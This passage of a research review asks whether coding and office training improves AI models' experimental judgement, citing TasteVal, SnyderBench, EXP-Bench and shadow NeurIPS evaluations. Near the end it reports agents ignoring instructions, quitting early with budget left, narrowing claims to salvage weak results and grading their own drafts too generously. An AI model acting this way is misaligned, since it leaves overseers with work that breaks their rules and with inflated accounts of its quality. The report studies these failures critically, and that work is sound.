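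Narrow training can also make a model slightly worse in other domains, even as it improves on the task it practises. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tracks a model through reinforcement learning on mathematics. After 100 steps, its accuracy had risen by 1.74 points on mathematics and fallen by 0.31 points in other domains, and the gap widened as training continued. Because the training was on mathematics, the result doesn't show what practice on software tasks would do.

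### From office work to software

A model can also improve at software engineering without being trained on it. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, trained the 122-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks (*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, 2026). The tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsing and files, and a successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns. None was a software-engineering task, though some required the model to type commands in a terminal, as a programmer would.

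The original model rarely completed these tasks, so it was first trained to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by Kimi K2.6, another downloadable model. It then went through reinforcement learning on the same 363 tasks. A program checked the final files against a list of criteria, and the reward was the fraction met. An attempt that met fewer than half of the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for effort. It got 0.05 for each of its first six tool calls, 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using several different tools.

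The trained model did better on all five outside benchmarks, including two that test software and command-line work:

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday tasks with many tools (Toolathlon) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| Calling functions correctly (BFCL-V4) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

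The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is about 42 more solved tasks out of 731, which is hard to explain by luck on the test alone. But Mehta and colleagues ran the full training only once, so we don't know how much the result would vary with another seed. They don't claim the gain is statistically significant.

The model also worked differently after training. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%. It added an average of 112 lines of code per attempt, down from 416, and reread less of what it had already seen. The training didn't reward any of these changes directly, though the effort reward did favour using tools and finishing.

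*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, a companion paper about the same training run, calls these habits "goal-directed execution": choosing the right immediate goal, keeping track of the situation, remembering the original request, and checking the outcome. It says the idea that long tasks produce these habits is still a hypothesis.

One of the data analysis examples is an A/B test, in which a company shows customers two versions of something and compares how they respond. The original model calculated the conversion rate by dividing clicks by store views, and got rates above 100%. The trained model worked out the order of the events and divided store views by clicks. A researcher needs to notice that kind of mistake. But this is a single case, and Mehta and colleagues looked mainly at pairs in which the original model had failed and the trained one had succeeded.

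The imitation stage makes the result harder to interpret. Kimi K2.6's training very probably included a lot of software, and Qwen may have copied working habits that Kimi learned there. If so, some of what looks like transfer from office work to software would come from Kimi's software training. Mehta and colleagues didn't test either stage on its own, so they can't say how much each contributed.

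Even so, office training raised the SWE-Bench Pro score by 5.8 points, compared with 4.7 points in the same company's coding study, which trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 software tasks. The gains aren't directly comparable, because the coding model started at 60.1% and had less room for easy gains. But if office tasks can improve software engineering this much, they might improve research as much as coding tasks do, which makes the coding experiments weaker evidence that coding in particular helps research.

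### From research papers to software

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce machine-learning papers, a task much closer to research. The model has to read a paper, then write and run the code for its experiments. The paper already gives the question and the method, so this is mostly practice at implementation.

The model was first trained to imitate thousands of attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which another language model graded its code against a detailed checklist. On PaperBench, a benchmark of the same kind of work, its score rose from 38.6 to 55.9 after imitation and to 62.6 after reinforcement learning.

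For the other benchmarks, Liu and colleagues compared the model only before and after reinforcement learning. Both versions had already been trained on Claude's attempts, so the differences may understate the effect of the whole training programme. The model solved 304 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified before reinforcement learning and 314 after. On a hard set of 48 command-line tasks, it solved 7 before and 8 after. Chance could easily explain both differences.

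They also used MLE-bench, which consists of past machine-learning competitions and ranks the agent's entry against those of the human competitors. Both versions submitted valid entries in 12 of the 22 competitions, and the final model did better than the earlier version in eight of those and worse in four. The final model won a gold medal and a bronze. The earlier version won one bronze, in a competition where the final model did worse and won no medal. The final model also submitted valid entries in two competitions where the earlier version had none, and neither version submitted a valid entry in the other eight.

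Liu and colleagues write that the model "generalizes to diverse machine learning competitions", but a single attempt at each competition is weak evidence for that. Reproducing papers and entering competitions both involve writing code that trains models, so we would expect them to share more skills than bug fixing and experimental design do. If transfer between reproducing papers and entering competitions is hard to detect, transfer between coding and judgement might be even harder to detect.

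### How close software-only training has come to a test of research

The coding study by Mehta and colleagues comes closest to addressing whether software practice helps with research. Its reward was stricter than the fraction of tests passed. An attempt that satisfied 3 of 12 new requirements earned 0.25, but one that satisfied all 12 and broke one existing feature earned nothing. This gives the model a reason to check for side effects, which an ordinary partial reward might not.

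After one pass through the 1,700 tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code did better on all six outside benchmarks. Mehta and colleagues pooled five of them, leaving out one that largely duplicates another, and estimate an average gain of 7 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 3 to 11. They describe the individual benchmarks as follows:

| Test | Before | After | Research-like content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
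| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | Some scientific computing and data science |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 | Some science and machine learning |
| SWE-Marathon | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | Some machine-learning engineering |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | None |

(The totals for Terminal-Bench 3 differ because eight of the trained model's runs failed for technical reasons.)

The reported Terminal-Bench results don't include separate scores for the scientific or machine-learning tasks, so the whole gain could come from system administration, or it could be largest in science. Even the scientific tasks require a specified result that a program can check, so success on them wouldn't show that the model had become better at choosing experiments.

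The most suggestive evidence is in the records of individual attempts. One task required a program to solve an equation in two dimensions, with no reference solution to compare against. The original model treated the problem as one-dimensional and checked its program against data it had generated under the same assumption, so the check could not have revealed the mistake. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked backwards to the input that should produce it, and ran its program on that input. This test showed that the program was unstable, and the model corrected it before submitting.

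This looks like experimental judgement, at least on a small scale, because the model set up a test that its own work could fail. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the training encouraged this by hiding the grader, so that a model had to produce its own evidence that an answer was right. That is plausible, but the attempts they read closely were mostly ones where the trained model had succeeded and the original had failed, which tends to make the trained model look more careful. They don't report how often either model made such checks across all the tasks. They also didn't compare the trained model with a copy trained on something other than coding, and their company sells the kind of data they were testing.

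None of these experiments isolates experimental judgement. None trains a model on software alone and then reports its performance on MLE-bench, PaperBench, or experiment design. The evidence on scientific reasoning is also thin. The general-knowledge test in Wei and colleagues' experiment includes science questions, but the score rose by only a third of a point, and remembering scientific facts differs from reasoning about an experiment.

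A first version of the missing experiment would not require any new training, because Cao and colleagues' software-trained model and the original Qwen3-32B are both available to download. Someone could give both models the same research problems and have a third program do the coding. Both models are weak by late-2026 standards, so they might do too badly for any difference to show. A stronger pair, plus a third copy trained on office work, would give a more useful answer.

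## Measuring experimental judgement apart from coding

None of those training experiments measured whether software practice made a model better at choosing and interpreting experiments. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research published TasteVal, a test that could measure this. A separate agent does all the coding, so a model's score depends on which experiments it chooses and what it concludes from them. TasteVal supplies the research problems, so it doesn't measure whether a model can find one worth working on.

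### How TasteVal divides the work

TasteVal has eight machine-learning problems, including selecting training data, training language models and defending models against hostile prompts. Two AI agents work on each problem. The Researcher, which is the model under test, describes an experiment in ordinary language, reads the resulting report and decides what to try next. It can't run Python or look at the code. The Coder, which writes and runs the code, is always Claude Opus 4.8.

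The Coder is told to contribute no judgement. If an experiment description leaves out something important, the Coder marks the experiment as failed and explains what was missing. It may not add comparisons that nobody requested, suggest a next step or explain a result. Two other AI models enforce these rules. One rejects experiment descriptions that contain code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other rejects reports that contain advice or reveal test-set results.

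Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight problems secret to keep them out of training data, but they published a similar one that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) to train a small language model on. The pool holds about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, and the score is the model's average error across the nine, weighted equally. There are 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. An obvious first experiment gives every language an equal share of about 55.5 million, which means repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. Perhaps that much repetition is wasteful and some of the Zulu share should go to Basque, or perhaps it would help more to strip out menus and cookie notices. A programmer could implement any of these ideas in an afternoon, but the Researcher doesn't have the resources to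 try them all.

Each run can last up to 120 hours, including up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for training AI models. Thinking time has no separate limit. The Researcher sees how each submission scores on a validation set, but the score on a hidden test set decides the result.

To measure human performance, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each problem, with the same budgets and Coder as the models. The Coder wasn't told whether it was working for a person or a model. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours on background reading, and they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The expert baseline is the best human attempt at each problem, so it is harder to match than a typical expert's performance.

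The division does not remove every advantage that coding practice might give, because a model that knows how training code works will probably write more complete instructions. The monitor rejected 233 descriptions per run from the old model GPT-3.5, but fewer than one per run from Claude Fable 5.1. It rejected between five and six per run from the experts, usually because something was missing. Rejected experiments use no computing time, though, so this advantage is probably small among the better models.

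Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the division holds models back because the Researcher can't see what is happening in the code. They had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent, and it did about as well as when it directed a separate copy of itself. The single agent carried out roughly three times as many training runs with no measurable benefit, which is what we would expect if the choice of experiments was the bottleneck.

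### The compute multiplier

TasteVal measures judgement by how much computing time it saves:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert baseline needs to reach a score ÷ GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score

A GPU hour is an hour of work on the chip. Suppose the expert uses the full 40 GPU hours, and a model passes the expert's final score after 20. The compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. Any improvement the model makes in its other 20 hours doesn't change the multiplier.

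If the model finishes behind the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the expert reached that score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the expert baseline needed less than three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

Each model attempts each problem six times, and Jaffe and Sherburn combine the results with a geometric mean, so that multipliers of 2 and 0.5 average to 1. Comparing a model directly with the experts works badly if the model never reaches the expert's first score or far exceeds the last one. They therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest models with Claude Opus 5, then convert the results into expert units using models that they can compare with both the experts and the reference model.

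The time saved is time on a single chip running one experiment after another. A multiplier of 2 doesn't mean that a developer could get the same results in the same time with half as many chips, because a researcher learns something between experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn also report a performance multiplier, which is based only on the final score, regardless of time. It is 0 for a deliberately naive solution and 1 for the expert baseline.

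### Models overtake the experts

Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.3. These are some of the results, roughly in order of release:

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval | Performance multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
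| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight problems, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between problems. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's number. The models are also cheap. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an average expert run, most of it salary.

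From 2023 until the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period and shows no statistically significant break.

The two trends can differ because progress within a run slows down. Suppose an expert works for 40 hours and reaches 90% of their final score in the first 10. A model that finishes at the 90% mark has a compute multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. If its successor matches the expert's final score, the multiplier is 40/40, or 1. The final score has risen by a ninth, while the compute multiplier has quadrupled.

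The table largely fits this pattern. Between o1 and GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose fourfold and the performance multiplier about threefold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose eightfold, but the performance multiplier rose by only about 60%. Some of the recent acceleration may therefore have happened because models reached the level where experts improve slowly. Consistent with this, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the recent doubling time gets longer when they cut all the runs short, though it stays within the original interval if they keep 10 hours or more. The saving in time is real either way, but it doesn't mean that models' judgement now improves almost five times as fast as it used to by every measure.

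### Noise, missing metrics and new ideas

Even the best models are careless about run-to-run variation. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured the spread between identical runs in their first experiment, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so it could mistake noise for a real improvement, as could a researcher who compares learning-rate schedules after running each only once.

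The experts also worked in smaller steps, usually changing one thing per experiment. In their best attempts, they proposed about 49 experiments per run and cancelled five. Fable 5.1 proposed about 24, often packed several training runs into one experiment, and rarely cancelled any unless there was a bug.

One reason Fable matched or beat the experts despite these habits may be that Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that can be scored quickly and with little noise. A single run is then a fairly good guide, so a researcher who never repeats one is misled less often. TasteVal may therefore overestimate how well these models would do on questions like the learning-rate example, where the noise was bigger than the effect.

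The problems are also unusually clean, because the Researcher always knows what it is trying to improve and can check its progress. To see how much this helps, Jaffe and Sherburn made messier versions of four problems. The instructions mentioned a hidden score but didn't explain how it worked, and the Researcher had no validation set. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. Both drops are more than half, but with only four problems neither is statistically significant. For Opus 5, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about four-fifths to no fall.

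The experts never attempted the messy versions, and they might have struggled too. The lower figures compare models that lacked the metric with experts who had it, so they probably understate how the models would do against experts who also lacked it. Both models sensibly built their own evaluation sets in almost every run. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its results on that part often predicted the real score poorly. Deciding what to measure is a large part of answering an open research question, and Opus 5 seems to have done it better here.

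Nor did any model invent a method. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5, with web access, sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes:

- **Tuned:** follows an existing recipe, perhaps with better settings.
- **Composed:** combines known components in a way that nobody had published.
- **Modified:** changes the structure of at least one known component.
- **Invented:** has at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature.

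None of the 540 was Invented, and none of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs was either, including failed ones. Most submissions from weaker runs were Tuned, while Composed was the most common class once a run's compute multiplier reached 0.5. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, the experts didn't invent anything either. Their final submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to improve results, and most ordinary research consists of combining known methods. A model can beat the experts on TasteVal by being very good at choosing and adapting what is already in the literature, so a high score doesn't show that it can invent new methods.

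### Predicting a result and choosing a next step

A researcher who can predict how experiments will turn out can skip those that would teach her little. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability in models by asking them to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs, given the earlier experiments in the same run. Guessing that the next score will equal the last one gives an error of 0.61 on their measure. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because identical experiments don't give identical scores. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

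In *rTaste* (2026), an agent reads a recent paper, proposes five inexpensive experiments, predicts their outcomes and ranks them. A separate program then attempts all five, which makes the agent's choice easier to assess than in ordinary research, where nobody learns what the rejected experiments would have shown. Agents did better than chance at picking the experiment that auditors valued most. But they were worse at judging their proposals than at making them, and organising the same model into a research team did not measurably improve the experiments.

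*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) narrows the test to a single decision. A model is shown the record of a long task up to some point and has to choose the better of two possible next steps. The correct answer is based on how the task's own grader scored what followed from each step. Two filters are meant to remove bad questions. The first targets questions that are too easy because one step looks better even without any knowledge of the task. The second targets questions that remain undecidable even when everything that followed, including the grades, is revealed.

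This kind of test needs no computing time for new experiments, and it works for any long task with a graded outcome. Researchers could use it to compare a model's decisions in software work with its decisions in machine-learning research, before and after training on coding. But a good step followed by clumsy work can still end in a poor grade, so the answer key partly reflects how well the agent did the rest of the task.

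### Why the cause of the rise is still open

The relation between TasteVal scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index changed at GPT-5.2. The compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before then, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since. Two straight lines that meet at GPT-5.2 account for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the multiplier.

Such a close fit doesn't show that judgement comes from general capability. A pair of lines plotted against release date fits just as well, at 96%, and release date doesn't cause good judgement. The index can't identify a cause because the method behind it, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, reduces each model's capability to a single number. Two models can have the same number even if one had more coding practice and the other is larger or reasons for longer.

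The bend is hard to explain with any simple account, since a point on the index now brings more than three times as many doublings as before. It could come from the slow part of the experts' progress, described above, or from a change in how developers train models. Developers may even have begun to train for experimental judgement itself, though Jaffe and Sherburn think this may not have happened yet.

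Longer reasoning could also explain part of the rise. When Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5 at several levels of effort, its compute multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. They then tried a scaffold that required the model to have written 200,000 tokens before it could wait idly for an experiment to finish, and the multiplier reached 2.11, close to that of Opus 5.5. In these runs the model often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, and listed in advance what would make it stop an experiment. The improvement from the new scaffold is not statistically significant on its own, but the whole range from 0.58 to 2.11 comes from one model with the same training. If reinforcement learning on code teaches models to make good use of long reasoning, it could raise their TasteVal scores without teaching them anything specific to experiments.

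Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these areas, and a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools, but it had too little early data to be sure.

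The early reasoning models are weak evidence against rapid transfer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were much better than GPT-4o at mathematics and programming, and reinforcement learning was central to their training. Yet their compute multipliers were 0.07 and 0.08, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o. If practice on checkable problems quickly improved experimental judgement, we might expect a larger difference. However, the intervals are wide and GPT-4o used a simpler scaffold, so these numbers don't rule out a moderate improvement. The big rise came a year or more later, after developers had changed many other things.

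### Work that is harder to score

METR has begun to measure both checkable work and work that depends more on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the latest results in November. In METR's original tests, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The update adds tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding tasks.

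The doubling time should be interpreted carefully, because equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks, before the November update, and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relationship between human time and difficulty for models was more regular for longer tasks, the range where today's models have their horizons.

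Two of METR's tasks depend heavily on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation takes something close to experimental judgement, since an evaluation is an experiment on a model and its designer has to decide what each result would mean. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

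Neither result shows whether models are getting better at such work. A count of useful designs stays at zero until one is good enough, so it wouldn't show a model's designs improving from hopeless to nearly usable. Scoring arguments is also fairly different from interpreting experiments, because there is no data to explain.

The gap between the two kinds of task could mean that coding practice improves only work that resembles coding, or that judgement is harder to learn by any method. On TasteVal, where the goal is clear, models already match good experts at choosing and interpreting experiments, so how clearly success is defined seems to matter at least as much as whether the task involves code.

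### Choosing the question

A researcher also has to choose the question, but TasteVal gives models the question. Developers don't seem to let AI agents make this choice yet. *rTaste* cites a METR risk assessment of agents at four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any company let agents decide its research agenda or budgets.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested how well AI models choose research questions in political science. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, is named after James Snyder, an expert on American politics who was one of Hall's advisers. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts after reading summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste.

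Doctoral students and AI models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they judged which design would more convincingly answer its own research question and, assuming nobody knew the answer yet, which proposal would teach us more about something important in American politics.

The models' research designs went from poor to excellent. Early models mostly proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which is weak because the two groups may differ in other ways. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all of the leading models released since January 2026 have won more often than they lost. These models look for natural experiments, situations in which something close to chance decided who was affected by a policy.

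The same models usually didn't choose better questions than Snyder. The graders found the models' questions substantially less valuable, even when the design was outstanding.

The improvement in design bears on the question of transfer because the models wrote no code. It occurred in a field far from machine learning, at nearly the same time as the change in the TasteVal trend. Something about the models released around then seems to have helped with experimental design generally. But Hall and Myers compared finished models, so the cause could as easily have been broader training data or greater size as coding practice.

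Beating Snyder on design is also easier than it sounds, because many of his papers are decades old and the models have presumably read about newer methods. New proposals by today's political scientists would be harder to beat. Also, nobody carried out the proposed studies. A natural experiment that looks convincing on one page may turn out to be flawed when the researcher sees the data. TasteVal, by contrast, runs every experiment that a model asks for and scores the result.

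Hall and Myers found that the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were good, and they suggest that models may have no clear target to aim for. The graders could still prefer Snyder's questions overall while disagreeing about which of the models' questions had merit, so the gap may be real. Hall and Myers also wonder whether people value a research question partly because a person came up with it. The graders didn't know who had written each question, so this can't easily explain the results unless they recognised the models' style.

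If experts can't agree on which research questions are good, that would be a problem for training as well as for testing. A developer who wanted to reward a model for choosing good questions would have to decide whose opinion to use, or wait to see which questions produced useful results. Coding tasks don't have this problem, because their tests give the same result every time.

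## Agents on research with a fixed score and on open questions

An agent given a whole research project has to write the code, choose the experiments and interpret the results. How well it does depends heavily on how precisely someone has defined success. The best agents now match or beat people at raising a fixed score, but in mid-2026 leading agents failed badly on two open research questions. About a year earlier, agents could rarely get an experiment to work.

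### When agents could rarely finish an experiment

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned 51 machine-learning papers into 461 research tasks. In each task, the agent gets a question that one of the papers answered, a rough description of the method, and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It has to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. OpenAI's o3-mini then compares the design, code and conclusion with the originals, and a separate program checks whether the code runs.

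No agent got more than 0.5% of the experiments completely right. Kon and colleagues also scored each stage separately. These are the percentages for four models in the same scaffold:

| Model | Design criteria met | Code components present | Code runs | Code is suitable and runs | Conclusion correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 18.4 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 2.9 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 14.9 | 13.4 |
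| Amazon Nova Pro | 18.2 | 19.5 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

Agents often wrote code that ran but didn't do what the experiment needed. Kon and colleagues tried Nova Pro on 56 tasks. Its code ran in about a quarter of them, but in none of those was it also suitable for the experiment. Of the faults they single out, the most frequent was leaving out part of the implementation (39.7%). Agents also set up the software environment wrongly (29.4%), made errors in their scripts (23.8%) and misclassified design variables (16.1%), for example by holding something fixed that the experiment needed to vary.

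The table suggests that agents need to get better at designing experiments as well as coding them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied 35% of the required code components but met only 16% of the design criteria. The design score is harsh, though, because it compares the agent's plan with the one in the paper, and a sound alternative can lose points.

The conclusions are even harder to interpret. o3-mini scored 21.0% on them, although it had suitable, working code only 2.9% of the time. Most of its correct conclusions therefore can't have come from a correct experiment. It may have guessed, or recalled a published result. (It was also marking its own work, since the judge and the contestant were the same model.)

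### Research with a scoreboard

Kirgis and colleagues list many scored research tasks, in which an agent tries to improve a number that people chose in advance. RE-Bench, from 2025, compares agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits. PostTrainBench, from 2026, gives the agent a fixed amount of time to train a small language model to do better on benchmark questions. In MLS-Bench, also from 2026, the agent has to improve a known method and can edit only a narrow part of the code.

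Wen and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and researchers study a small version of this by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. Wen and colleagues had several agents work in parallel on better ways to do this, and a program scored each method by how well the stronger model performed afterwards. The agents did better than human researchers, but Kirgis and colleagues describe the comparison as bounded, so it doesn't show what people could have achieved without those limits.

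Agents have also beaten people at optimising the training of a small model about as capable as GPT-2, and at improving the software for an automated experiment loop. In both cases, a program could score each attempt.

Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has an agent repeatedly change a small model's training code, check the score, and keep or discard the change. Faster coding allows more trials, so agents could win on scored tasks with only mediocre judgement about what to try. Speed can't be the whole explanation, though, because models also match experts on TasteVal, where they do none of the coding.

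Agents didn't choose the score in any of these projects. In the weak-to-strong project, people had already turned a broad worry about supervision into a quantity that a program could compute. That step is a large part of the research, and we shouldn't credit the agents with it.

Agents don't always use all the time they have, even when they have a fixed score to improve. The PostTrainBench leaderboard notes that GPT-5.5 kept stopping before its time ran out, so someone had to prompt it to continue.

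### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on questions that required them to decide for themselves what counts as an answer. Other developers had done this by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. A system called AI Scientist-v2 got one of its three papers past the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes, and conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

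Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but hadn't made them public, gave an agent the central question of each paper, and asked each team to review what the agent produced on its question. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

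One project, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt. The aim was to find out how these personas are structured and how well developers can control them. The other project, from researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, was about TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. Such a model can make errors when new data differ from the data it learned from, and the task was to design a way to detect the difference.

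Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 in model credits, further credits for renting GPUs, its own Linux machine and web access. It could start copies of the model, called subagents, one of which acted as a conference reviewer and saw only the finished paper. It could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agents originally had five days. At the deadline they handed in drafts they had rated "Weak Reject" themselves, with a list of what they would do with more time, so Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day. The only other human help was fixing a bug in OpenClaw and asking the agents to rewrite the drafts to be more readable.

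The agents did all of the engineering. They debugged their GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments, fetched reviews by email and assembled complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and got them running. The bug in OpenClaw was the only technical obstacle that the agents didn't overcome. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, and nine of the eleven who answered expected them to. That was a reasonable guess, given how agents had done on EXP-Bench a year earlier.

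The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the Personas paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". He said that the personality traits looked hand-picked, that the agent had used little training data without saying why, and that one measure might have been circular. Viet Nguyen objected to the central argument of the TabPFN paper. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would.

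Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. The Personas agent found something they thought might be interesting. Training a model on harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but in the agent's experiment, training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

So the agents started with reasonable ideas, but they went wrong after disappointing early results and sometimes after encouraging ones.

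### Five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues read through the agents' logs and identified five recurring problems.

The agents had a poor sense of what a publishable result requires. They tested ambitious hypotheses on small datasets that were synthetic or chosen by hand, and when they saw no effect, they reported that as a finding. This concludes too much from too little evidence, as does dropping a learning-rate schedule after one unlucky run. The agents were also too generous as reviewers, mostly giving "Weak Reject" to papers that the human experts judged much worse.

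The agents were uncreative about fixing a weak design. The subagent that reviewed the drafts never accepted one, and together the AI reviews raised many of the criticisms the human reviewers later made. But these reviews listed serious flaws alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. When an agent needed to design a better experiment, it typically added a caveat or narrowed its claim instead. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The agents also put too much trust in the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

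Neither agent started over. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. With more than 100 hours left, it changed its goal from finding a detector to arguing that no detector of this kind could exist. The Personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it saw some basic positive results from one and stopped exploring after five hours. Either agent could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing about the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

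The test's design may partly explain this. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed to find an answer, which made a paper full of negative results more attractive. Even so, a human researcher with four days left would probably have tried something else.

The agents also misjudged their time and money. Both could check their budgets at any time, yet ended with more than half of their model credits unspent. One declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models have learned from human writing how much a person can do in a day. Agents can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but they don't seem to take this into account.

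Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. They acknowledged the rules about how long to explore and later ignored them. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have got them rejected without review. On a long run, the scaffold has to compress the record of earlier work to fit what the model can read at once, and Kirgis and colleagues think instructions got lost this way.

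The first three problems are failures of experimental judgement. The last two could ruin a long software project just as easily, but they don't always. A similar agent using the older Opus 4.6 had built and shipped an iPhone app by itself.

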